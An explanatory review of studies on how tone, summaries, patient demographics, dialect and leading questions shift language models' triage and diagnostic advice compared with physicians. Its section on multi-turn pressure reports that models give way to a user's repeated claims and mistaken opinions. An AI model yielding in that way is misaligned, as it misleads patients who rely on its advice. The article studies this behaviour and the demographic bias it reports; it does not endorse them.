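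Results in an appendix to the paper suggest that colorful language changed the students' advice a great deal. The majority of students and the majority of models agreed about self-management in 38% of the original cancer cases and 94% of the colorful versions. The researchers attribute the increase to fewer recommendations of self-management and more tests. But the models were already recommending self-management to almost nobody, so the students must have accounted for most of the change. If the models' majority answer was no throughout, the share of cancer patients for whom most students recommended self-management fell from roughly 60% to under 10%.

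### Summaries and simulated conversations

The AI-written formats also strongly affected the students' advice. When students read a summary instead of the original vignette, they recommended self-management over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. Case by case, the students' advice changed about 20% more than the models' did.

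Gourabathina and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The AI-written text may leave out or play down clinical details, or models may understand AI-written text better than people do. Their sample case supports the first explanation. In it, a 45-year-old man has had an itchy rash on his eyebrows and around his nose for eight months, and an examination finds greasy yellow scale there and mild white scale across his scalp. The AI-written summary leaves out his age and sex and gives no sign that a doctor examined him. It also adds that he has no known allergies, which is not in the vignette, although the prompt told the "patient" to use only the facts in the case.

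The researchers judged the summaries good by standard measures of text overlap, but on average only about 39% of the words in the original vignette appeared in the summary. Some of the missing words must have been paraphrased, but the measure can't distinguish a paraphrase from a lost symptom.

The models' stable recommendations don't necessarily reflect good judgment, because a model that recommends a test for nearly every patient will recommend one even when the summary omits the finding that justified it.

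Students also recommended a visit less often when the "doctor" asked more questions in the simulated conversation (a correlation of −0.56, against −0.26 for the models). The researchers found that the long conversations were repetitive, and they suspect that students took the repetition as a sign that the case wasn't urgent. The cases themselves could also explain the correlation. GPT-4 was told to keep asking questions until it was confident of a diagnosis, and it may have needed more of them for vague complaints than for dramatic ones.

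If practicing doctors respond as the students did, a hospital that uses AI to summarize patients' accounts should worry about how doctors read the summaries as well as what the model would advise.

### Ten physicians and five models

*Sense and Sensitivity* fixed the most obvious weakness of MedPerturb by recruiting ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Seven were American, and most worked in family or internal medicine. The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios made from 1,954 cases, which include Reddit posts, cancer messages, exam-style vignettes and script concordance tests. These tests describe a patient, propose an action and then add a new finding. The physicians gave 7,356 readings, three for each of 2,454 scenarios, so the comparisons between physicians and models cover about two fifths of the benchmark.

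OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the rewrites and was also one of the five models tested. The others were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B, and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. All five date from 2024 or 2025. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer was used.

Each case's gold label was the majority verdict of the three physicians who read the original version. The accuracies below are for the original versions, averaged over the three triage questions.

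| Rater | Accuracy on original texts (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7 |
| Physicians | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 |

A program that gave every case the more common answer would score 83.8% to 85.5%, depending on the question, which is higher than DeepSeek or MedGemma. The physicians have an advantage on the original messages, because each physician's reading is one of the three votes that set the gold label. Other physicians read the rewrites and don't have this advantage, so any fall in the physicians' accuracy after a rewrite is somewhat exaggerated.

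Colorful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and Qwen's by 15.91. DeepSeek lost over 12 points with every kind of rewrite. MedGemma never lost more than 3.62 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy of any rater, which left less room for a drop.

The appendix gives larger losses for tone than this, but the researchers warn against reading them as the effect of tone. Only the Reddit posts and cancer messages have tone rewrites, while the baseline in those tables pools all four sources, and the Reddit posts are the hardest for every rater. The paper also breaks accuracy down by source, which allows a fair comparison of the same two sources before and after the colorful rewrite. In that comparison, GPT-4o loses about 10 points and Qwen about 16, close to the headline figures. The physicians lose about 5, about half as much as GPT-4o, and some of that loss comes from the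 head start.

### Whether tone is clinical evidence

A patient's hedging can be a clue to how severe a symptom is, so a model may be right to change its advice when a message is reworded in a different tone. Counting that change as an error would be unfair.

This objection applies strongly to the tone rewrites in MedPerturb, which Llama-3-8B wrote. In one of the original messages, a 58-year-old woman on chemotherapy for bowel cancer that has spread writes that she almost passed out getting out of bed and that her husband caught her. The uncertain version says only that she "might have almost passed out," and adds that she suspects low blood pressure and wonders whether to drink some water or take a break. The colorful version says she is "totally freaked out" and adds a question about whether she should go to the emergency room. The uncertain rewrites also lengthened the Reddit posts from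 an average of 164 words to 264. So much new text probably changed the clinical picture in some cases, and the students' response to the colorful versions suggests that it did.

The rewrites in *Sense and Sensitivity* are more restrained. GPT-4o was instructed to use at most one or two hedges or intensifiers per sentence and to keep the patient's question intact. In one case, a patient with stomach pain reports eating "something somewhat spicy" for lunch, which the uncertain version changes to "something possibly spicy." All five models recommended tests for the uncertain version but not for the original. A majority of the physicians recommended no tests for either version.

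In another case, a cancer patient has had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week and asks whether it is a side effect of treatment. The uncertain version mentions "some difficulty swallowing" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models (all but Llama) recommended a visit and tests for the original but neither for the uncertain version. The physicians wanted both for each version. Their judgment seems clearly better here, because a week of painful swallowing during cancer treatment needs attention whatever the patient thinks is causing it, even if "likely" nudges the reader toward a harmless explanation.

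The researchers' general response to the objection is to analyze the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table shows the change in each rater's accuracy on those cases, in percentage points. Each of the four rewrite columns averages the paper's separate results for the three triage questions.

| Rater | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colorful | Uncertain | Overall, as reported |
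|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −9.5 | −11.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.9 | −15.8 | −13.7 | −13.4 | −14.2 |

(The paper's summary table says that DeepSeek lost 12.5 points on VISIT, but the detailed results give 22.5, and only the larger figure produces the overall loss of 14.2.)

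The selection nearly guarantees the physicians' +0.8, but the models' losses are informative because nothing in the selection forces a model's accuracy to fall, and doctors gave the same verdict twice on each case that was kept. The researchers call the remaining losses a conservative lower bound on how much the models respond to surface features.

The selection makes a large difference for GPT-4o, though. Its loss with colorful language falls from about 10 points to 5.4, so roughly half of the effect came from cases in which the physicians' majority also changed. Qwen's loss falls only from 15.9 points to 14.8. The paper's comment that the losses mostly remain nearly as large is right for Qwen but not for GPT-4o, which best represents the commercial chatbots of its time.

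The half that disappeared may not reflect clinical evidence in the tone. On the self-management question, the physicians' majority changed in 59 of 223 cases after the colorful rewrite. Different physicians read the two versions, and some of those majorities would have changed even if both panels had read the same text. No second panel read the originals, so nobody knows how many. Dropping these cases therefore removes borderline patients as well as patients whose story the rewrite altered, and a model is likely to waver on borderline patients whatever the wording.

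DeepSeek also may not have been reacting to tone or gender. It lost 21 to 24 points on VISIT with each of the four rewrites, and the losses should differ more than that, since swapping "he" for "she" has little in common with adding "maybe." A cause that all the rewrites share seems more likely, such as GPT-4o's writing habits or a difference in how the researchers processed the rewritten files. A GPT-4o paraphrase that left tone and gender unchanged would help settle this, but the benchmark doesn't include one. Qwen's pattern is similar but milder. The results for GPT-4o and Llama look more like a true effect of tone, because on average both models lost at least twice as much with tone as with gender.

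The three yes/no questions are also too coarse to prove that two messages are clinically equivalent, as the researchers acknowledge. A physician might want to see one patient today and the other next week and still answer yes for both. Like the 2025 experiment, this study is also limited by its use of machine-written rewrites.

On balance, the objection undermines the tone results in MedPerturb but only weakens those in *Sense and Sensitivity*. GPT-4o and Llama probably change some advice because of tone alone, which lowers their accuracy by around 5 points on cases where physicians see no reason to change the advice. This is much less than the main reported losses of 10 to 16 points.

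### Too little care or too much

The 2025 experiment emphasized patients who were steered away from care, whereas MedPerturb and *Sense and Sensitivity* find that models recommend too much care. Both findings can be true of the same model because the studies use different baselines. The 2025 rates compare a model's advice on a rewritten message with its own advice on the original, while the newer studies mainly compare models with people. For example, if physicians would see 70 of 100 patients, a model might send 90 to the clinic, then 85 after a change of tone. The 2025 method would count that change as reduced care, although the model would still be sending in 15 more patients than the physicians would.

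This explains MedPerturb's result but not all of *Sense and Sensitivity*, which also reports that unnecessary care often increases after a rewrite. Like the 2025 claim, that finding concerns change from a baseline, but the change is in the opposite direction.

The paper plots the rates of missed and unnecessary care on a graph without tabulating them, but for visits the published scores allow an estimate. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the physicians' majority wanted a visit. Let *t* be the share of those cases in which a rater also advised one, and *u* the share of the remaining cases in which the rater correctly advised none. Then

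accuracy = *s* · *t* + (1 − *s*) · *u*

balanced accuracy = (*t* + *u*) / 2

The paper reports both kinds of accuracy. If a visit was the more common verdict, which seems a safe assumption for this mix of cases, *s* lies between 0.838 and 0.855. The two equations then give *t* and *u*. The table uses 0.845, and any other value in the range changes the results by about one point. The table compares the originals with the gender-swapped versions, which cover the same mix of sources. For the tone rewrites, *s* is unknown.

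| Rater | Needed visits missed, original (%) | Unneeded visits advised, original (%) | Needed visits missed, gender swapped (%) | Unneeded visits advised, gender swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 13 | 19 | 31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 62 | 2 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 16 | 22 | 38 | 54 |
| MedGemma-27B | 29 | 35 | 29 | 38 |

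The rates of unneeded visits are rough because they are based on only about 100 cases, but they still show how different the models are. Llama missed almost no patients who needed a visit, but it also advised one for most of those who didn't. MedGemma often made both mistakes. On the original cases, GPT-4o made both slightly less often than the physicians, so the general claim that models over-recommend care doesn't fit the strongest model in the group, at least for visits.

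Qwen's row explains most of the apparent conflict. After the gender swap, Qwen missed three times as many needed visits as before and advised more than twice as many unneeded ones, so researchers could find either reduced care or more unnecessary visits, depending on which they counted. Most patients in the benchmark need a visit, so the missed visits outnumber the extra ones, and the number of patients Qwen sends to a clinic falls from about 81 in 100 to about 73. That overall rate doesn't show that the swap made Qwen worse at telling patients who need a visit from those who don't.

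The balance between the two errors also depends on the product and on how sick the patient is. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, is newer than any of the models above. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine*, reports its answers to 60 clinician-written vignettes, each under 16 conditions. It did worst on the mildest and the most serious cases. In 52% of true emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), it correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, while race and gender had no significant effect.

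OpenEvidence, a reference tool for physicians, by contrast errs toward caution in a similar test, judging by the title of Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. A finding that models on average recommend too many visits and tests is therefore no reassurance to someone who describes an emergency calmly.

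## Stated gender and other facts about who the patient is

The patient's race and gender had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, but most experiments of this kind have found that such details change a language model's recommendations. Researchers add a label such as "Black," "homeless" or "high-income" to a clinical case and leave the symptoms and test results the same. Unlike a typo, a label is a fact about the patient, and a doctor sometimes has good reason to use it. Interpreting these experiments therefore depends on knowing which labels should matter in which cases.

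### Emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The models, all from early 2025 or before, produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six for each combination of case, background and model.

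*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a framework for introducing AI into medicine, summarizes the results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. That ratio could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, and the second would affect far more patients. The models also recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and survived a correction for the number of comparisons.

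Including an unlabelled version of each case helps show which label causes a difference. Suppose a model orders a scan for 60% of high-income patients and 50% of low-income ones. If the rate for unlabelled patients is 50%, the high-income label is increasing scans, and if it is 60%, the low-income label is reducing them. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, a 2026 follow-up by Tessler, Omar and colleagues, presented each of 100 synthetic emergency cases in a neutral form and with 33 sociodemographic labels. A label with no social meaning, such as the patient's favorite sport, would be a useful second control, like the plain paraphrases in *Compared to What?*.

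Omar and colleagues argue that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines support the differences they found. This is convincing for income and imaging, since a high salary doesn't make a fracture or a bleed more likely. It's less convincing for homelessness, since a patient with an infected leg wound and nowhere to wash it may need a hospital bed, while a patient with a home could take antibiotics there. The argument is partly convincing for sexual orientation and gender identity. Gay and transgender people have higher rates of depression, which could justify a question about mood but not a psychiatric assessment for a sprained ankle. Extra care can also do harm, because an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes the patient to risk.

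### When a patient's sex should change the advice

Many diseases are somewhat more common in one sex, but that justifies different advice only when it changes what the doctor should do. Let *p*<sub>F</sub> and *p*<sub>M</sub> be the probability of a disease in a woman and a man with the same symptoms, and let *t* be the probability above which a test is worth doing. Sex should change the advice about that test when *t* lies between *p*<sub>F</sub> and *p*<sub>M</sub>, and not otherwise.

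A 28-year-old woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen could have an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. If the chance of that is 3% and a pregnancy test is worth doing when the chance is above 0.5% (both numbers are invented), she should have the test. A man with the same pain has no chance of an ectopic pregnancy, so the test is pointless for him. A model that gave both patients the same advice would be consistent, but its advice would be wrong for one of them.

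Suppose a patient is suddenly short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The symptoms might suggest a 20% chance of a clot in a man and 25% in a woman, because she might be taking a contraceptive pill. If a scan is worth doing whenever the chance is above 2%, both patients should have one. Panic attacks are also more common in women, but that is no reason to skip the scan, because a clot can kill quickly.

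Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool in which doctors compare their own list of possible diagnoses with an expert's. They chose cases for which the list should be the same whatever the patient's race or gender. They therefore excluded lower abdominal pain, but they kept a case of pulmonary embolism.

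In that case, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women than for men (average rank 7.5 versus 8.6 in a list of ten). Zack and colleagues find this troubling, even if it partly reflects how common the disorder is in each sex. However, GPT-4 almost always ranked the clot first, whatever the patient's race or gender, so a doctor using its list would have looked for a clot in both women and men. By the threshold test, the difference in ranking did not change the most urgent advice.

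Misjudging whether a patient's sex matters in a case distorts a study's result. Suppose researchers swap the patient's gender in 100 cases that they consider unaffected by sex, but the correct advice depends on sex in 10 of them, as it does for the abdominal pain. A model that advised every patient correctly would change its advice in those 10 cases, and the researchers would report a 10% rate of gender bias. A model that ignored gender would score 0%, even though it gave one of the two patients in each of those 10 cases the wrong advice. For comparison, gender swaps changed answers on MANAGE by 7.8 points in the 2025 MIT experiment.

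Researchers can also hide bias by excluding too many cases. If they drop every case of chest pain because heart disease differs between women and men, they lose the cases in which a model might mistake a woman's heart attack for anxiety.

Keyword filters like MedPerturb's probably miss some relevant cases. A patient who describes only a stabbing pain low on the right side, for example, uses none of the filter's keywords. Choosing cases by their list of diagnoses, as Zack and colleagues did, works better because it targets the decision itself. They acknowledge that an expert's list might still differ between groups for some of their 19 cases.

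### GPT-4 and the models that followed

Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 each of the 19 cases with the patient described as a woman or a man from one of four racial or ethnic groups, and ran each version 25 times. In 7 of the cases, the stated gender, race or ethnicity significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One was a sexually active teenager whose sore throat came from mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time for White patients, but only 84% of the time for Black men and 64% for Hispanic and Asian men. In the remaining runs for those men, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first.

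GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging for 34% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 58% of answers about a woman and 71% of answers about a man. But GPT-4 didn't consistently do worse for any one group. For example, it rated White men as more likely to exaggerate their pain than Asian, Black or Hispanic patients of either sex. Omar and colleagues later found that models recommended more urgent care and invasive procedures for patients labelled Black. The two studies therefore don't support a general claim that models give Black patients less care.

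The 2024 study's most quoted figure comes from a different task, in which GPT-4 wrote sample cases for medical students. Of its 1,000 cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more common in people of African ancestry, 966 had a Black patient. Docking, Li and colleagues repeated the task in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early-2025 models that reason before answering. Across 18 diseases, the share of Black patients exceeded the true share by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini, 31 for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for GPT-4. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figure from the original paper instead of rerunning the model.

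This test is weak evidence about advice to patients. A model asked for one example case of a disease may reasonably describe a typical patient, and since each request is separate, it can describe the same one a thousand times. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility too. The harm is to students, who would rarely see a White patient with sarcoidosis in their practice cases.

In the 2024 study *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the patient's sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected answers from the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan more often than education did. For example, Qwen recommended pain medication less often for women.

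### Tests that found no effect

According to UCLA Health's *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and triage health conditions*, GPT-4 diagnosed and triaged patients about as well as board-certified physicians, and its performance did not vary by race or ethnicity. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zack and colleagues, since overall accuracy can stay the same while answers to particular cases change with the patient's race.

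The ChatGPT Health test is newer but small, and TechBriefly (2026) reported that its confidence intervals did not rule out clinically meaningful differences. If its 960 answers were split evenly between women and men, and about half of each group's answers recommended a given level of care, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly six percentage points. In the study by Omar and colleagues, which had 1.7 million answers, a gap well under one point could be statistically significant. The size of an effect matters more than its statistical significance, especially when comparing studies of such different sizes.

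*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) criticizes the ChatGPT Health test for forcing the system to choose one of four letters and preventing it from asking clarifying questions. The paper disputes the high rate of missed emergencies found in the test, but its criticism also affects the finding about race and gender, because a single letter for urgency can't show whether women got fewer scans or more suggestions that they were anxious.

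ChatGPT Health is the only 2026 system in these tests of stated race and gender. Its result is encouraging but too imprecise to show that newer models have stopped responding to such labels.

### Personas in drug-safety predictions

In *Robust or Suggestible?*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) added social details to prompts asking language models to predict side effects. They used 1,000 reports about cancer patients from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex, weight, disease and medication, and asked whether a particular adverse event would happen. They also added one of 25 personas, such as "a homeowner," and told the model to answer as a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient. The models were ChatGPT-4o, from 2024, and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical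 model.

The table shows accuracy for some of the personas when the model answered as a general practitioner.

| Persona | ChatGPT-4o (%) | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing homelessness | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| Homeowner | 51.8 | 50.1 |
| Less than high school education | 59.8 | 73.7 |
| Postgraduate degree | 54.8 | 45.9 |
| Jewish | 69.8 | 61.4 |
| Christian | 69.3 | 61.2 |
| Atheist | 67.8 | 57.2 |
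| "Religious" | 55.7 | 57.2 |

These accuracy figures measure only how often a model answered yes. Every case came from a report of an event that had occurred, so the correct answer was always yes, and a program that said yes to everything would score 100%. ChatGPT-4o's 76.3% for homeless patients means that it predicted harm for them more often than for homeowners, not that it understood their risks better.

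The prompt also encouraged the behavior that the researchers wanted to detect. In it, they told the model that the answer without any role or persona was "Yes", then told it to incorporate the persona and re-evaluate. A model following those instructions would have to treat the persona as relevant. Liu and colleagues didn't run the models without a persona, so they can't tell how much any persona changed the answers.

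The comparison between personas is still useful because the rest of the prompt was the same. It shows that models use stereotypes when told to consider a patient's social background. In one explanation, a model wrote that a retired woman was less likely to have abdominal discomfort because she had fewer work-related stressors. ChatGPT-4o's answers about religion are harder to explain by stereotype. It predicted harm at nearly the same rate for Jewish, Christian and atheist patients, but 12 to 14 percentage points less often for patients described only as "Religious." The wording of the label seems to have affected its predictions more than the group the label described.

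### Identity signaled by dialect, language or voice

Patients often don't state their race when they ask a chatbot for advice, but their name, dialect or earlier conversations may suggest it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether these signals have the same effect. They made 4,440 health questions by combining 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care, and added questions about salaries and the law. They signaled that a user was Black or White through a first name, a stated label or earlier conversations. For Black users, they also had GPT-5 nano translate the questions into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. The models were GPT-5.2, OpenAI's frontier model from late 2025, and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B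 and OLMo2-7B.

For each question, the researchers measured how much each signal changed the model's answer compared with no signal, then correlated those changes between signals. If every signal for a Black user had the same effect, the correlations would be close to 1. Averaged over the three kinds of advice, the correlation was 0.99 between different lists of names, 0.84 between names and stated labels, and only 0.49 between dialect and the other signals.

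The results of a bias study can depend on how it signals race. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and stated labels often produced one. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favor Black users with some signals and White users with others. A researcher who tested only names could reasonably report that a model treats Black and White users alike, but the same model might respond differently to African American English.

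Dialect's low correlation with the other three signals may partly reflect a difference in method, because those signals added text before an unchanged question, whereas dialect changed the question itself. Rewriting the question can also change its meaning. The study changed "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" to "I *done had* unexplained weight loss for two days." In African American English, "done" usually marks something completed, so a reader could think that the weight loss had stopped. The study also didn't test a nonstandard dialect associated with White speakers, so its results can't separate a reaction to race from a reaction to nonstandard grammar.

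Outside medicine, nonstandard English does lower accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that translating questions into other varieties of English reduced models' scores, with particularly large losses for African American and Singaporean English. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by up to 20 points on questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Selecting those questions exaggerates the loss, because some of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses.

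A patient's language can also suggest where they live. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. Gemini rated the severity of the symptoms between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and never in Japanese or Hindi. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate by up to 76.7 percentage points for non-English prompts. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the rate for English prompts from 30% to 6.7%.

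Some of this could be sensible, since countries differ in where patients with such symptoms should go. But an immigrant in Chicago who wrote in Hindi without mentioning the city could get less urgent advice than a neighbor writing in English. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, with 30 runs per condition, so the fall from 30% to 6.7% means nine answers became two.

None of these studies of dialect and language measured whether the medical advice was right. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, measured accuracy on 1,000 MedQA cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, retold each case in a clinical voice, a socioeconomic voice shaped by worries about money and work, and a cultural voice shaped by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The prompts for the retellings excluded demographic labels. Twelve open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, answered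 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice.

In the cultural-voice version of one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, although the patient had denied having any. When the case was written in the clinical voice, 8 of 11 chose the correct diagnosis.

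The retellings differ in length and content as well as voice. The socioeconomic and cultural versions are more than twice as long as the clinical ones, about half of them don't give the patient's age as a number, and most add some clinically relevant detail. In the 106 questions where both versions gave the age and added at most one such detail, the gap was 6.5 points instead of 9.6. Singh and colleagues don't claim that the manner of speaking alone causes the gap, and they describe the voices as templates rather than portraits of real communities.

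They also tested ways to reduce the gap. Telling a model to ignore how the patient describes symptoms narrowed the gap by only 14%. Having the same model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical vignette, then answer from the rewrite, halved the gap and raised accuracy on the socioeconomic and cultural versions by 3.9 points. But the rewrites sometimes included plausible details the patient never mentioned.

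## Leading, anxious and everyday wording of the same medical question

The retellings by Singh and colleagues changed several things about a patient's account at once. Other researchers have run narrower tests, in which they made a question leading, added a sentence expressing worry, replaced technical terms with everyday ones, or put a false claim into the prompt.

### Leading questions about treatments

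Patients might ask whether a treatment works or whether it is ineffective, depending on whether they have heard good or bad things about it. The clinical trials are the same either way, so both questions should lead to the same conclusion. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

The researchers started from 629 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of all the trials of a treatment. A small model, Qwen3 4B, successfully extracted the main treatment and condition from 368 of them. The researchers inserted each of these pairs into 16 question templates, each with a positive and a negative version, which made 11,776 questions. For example, "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" is paired with "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" Other templates ask whether a treatment is safe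 or dangerous, worth the money or not, or as good or bad as a friend, a website, an AI or the patient's doctor claimed.

Eight models answered the questions. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and the others were two Llama models, two sizes of Qwen3 and two small medical models called HuatuoGPT-o1. Each model got the question and the abstracts of the trials in the review, and was asked to answer in about 150 words with citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each answer according to whether it implied that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two answers counted as agreeing if they got the same label.

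Yun and colleagues also asked the positive question twice, to measure how often the label changes when the wording doesn't.

| Questions | Agreement, positive question asked twice (%) | Agreement, positive and negative question (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 templates | 76.2 | 72.0 | −4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | −3.0 |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4 | 70.7 | −7.7 |

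Agreement between answers fell for all eight models when one version was worded negatively, and the overall difference is highly significant. But it is much smaller than the background variation. Out of 100 pairs of answers, about 24 disagreed when the question was identical and about 28 when one version was negative, so the negative wording added only about 4 disagreements per 100 pairs.

Some of those 28 disagreements are also legitimate, because questions that Yun and colleagues describe as equivalent can call for different answers. A good answer to "Are there studies showing that caffeine is harmful for asthma?" discusses side effects, while a good answer to the positive version discusses breathing. The largest effect came from the "How effective" and "How ineffective" pair. Yun and colleagues suggest that this question leaves the model to weigh the evidence by itself, but the effect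 may also arise because "How ineffective is it?" assumes the treatment fails, and few patients would write it.

The agreement rate also doesn't show which way the conclusions moved. If the negative wording made models more pessimistic about treatments, that would be a worrying kind of flattery, but the rate counts it the same as a much less important shift from "the same" to "uncertain." Gemini's labels are also imperfect. Gemini was right 66.7% of the time on a harder test of the same kind, and the team did not systematically check its labels against human readers.

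### Pressure over several turns

In the four-turn conversations, the patient first asks how effective (or ineffective) the treatment is, then reports a friend's experience and many online testimonials. In the third turn, the patient concludes that the treatment must be safe, or dangerous, and asks the model to confirm it. In the fourth, the patient thanks the model for its advice and says they will go ahead with the treatment or avoid it.

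The 7.7-point drop is more than twice the drop for single questions, but the two aren't directly comparable because every conversation opens with the "How effective" question, which was the most sensitive of the single questions. Better evidence is that, for most models, the gap between the repeated and opposed versions grew from turn to turn within the conversations and was generally widest at the fourth. GPT-5.1 and the larger HuatuoGPT-o1 were the exceptions.

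By the fourth turn, though, the patient is doing much more than rewording a question. The final message contains no question and credits the model with a recommendation it may never have made. A model that accepts this is failing to correct a misunderstanding. The earlier replies also stay in the conversation, so a small difference in the first answer can affect all the later ones. The result is good evidence that models give way to sustained pressure, but weaker evidence that they react to wording.

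### Everyday words with the evidence supplied

Yun and colleagues expected plain language to make leading questions more effective. They simplified the wording of treatments and conditions to roughly a fifth-grade reading level, and a physician and a health communication expert reviewed the new wording. For example, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

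This made almost no difference. In the plain version, agreement was 75.5% for repeated questions and 71.9% for opposed ones, compared with 76.1% and 71.5% for the same two types of question in technical language. (The paper counts 726 plain questions, but its total of 6,614 question pairs only adds up if these are 726 pairs.)

The result depends on the models having been given the trial abstracts. The plain question about womb cancer omits the words "radiotherapy" and "chemotherapy," and a model could recover them only from the abstracts. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that had to search for the trials itself might find different ones for the plain question. The experiment shows that models can connect lay terms to technical documents, but it did not test whether they would find the right documents.

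### Urgency, first person and hidden answer options

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) looked at diagnosis instead of treatment. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 949 exam questions from MedQA and 921 from MedXpertQA, a much harder set. In the baseline version, the model had to name the diagnosis without seeing the answer options. The researchers ran everything five times and used another model to mark the answers. GPT-4.1-mini got 59.9% right on MedQA and 19.3% on MedXpertQA.

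The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They added a sentence about the patient's worry and sense of urgency, retold the case in the first person, or added the user's mistaken opinion about the answer. In other versions they showed the answer options, as in an exam, or deleted part of the clinical information.

They report how often an answer switched between right and wrong, and the accuracy afterwards. The two numbers together give the switches in each direction. If *s* is the share of answers that switched and *d* is the change in accuracy, then

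right to wrong = (*s* − *d*) / 2

wrong to right = (*s* + *d*) / 2

On MedQA, for example, the sentence about urgency switched 13.6% of answers and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so 7.4% went from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right. The table gives the change in accuracy in points and all other figures as percentages of the questions.

| Change to the question | MedQA: right to wrong | MedQA: wrong to right | MedQA: accuracy | MedXpertQA: right to wrong | MedXpertQA: wrong to right | MedXpertQA: accuracy |
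|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency and anxiety added | 7.4 | 6.2 | −1.2 | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| First person | 7.8 | 7.5 | −0.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| User's mistaken opinion added | 21.2 | 10.5 | −10.7 | 13.8 | 10.9 | −2.9 |
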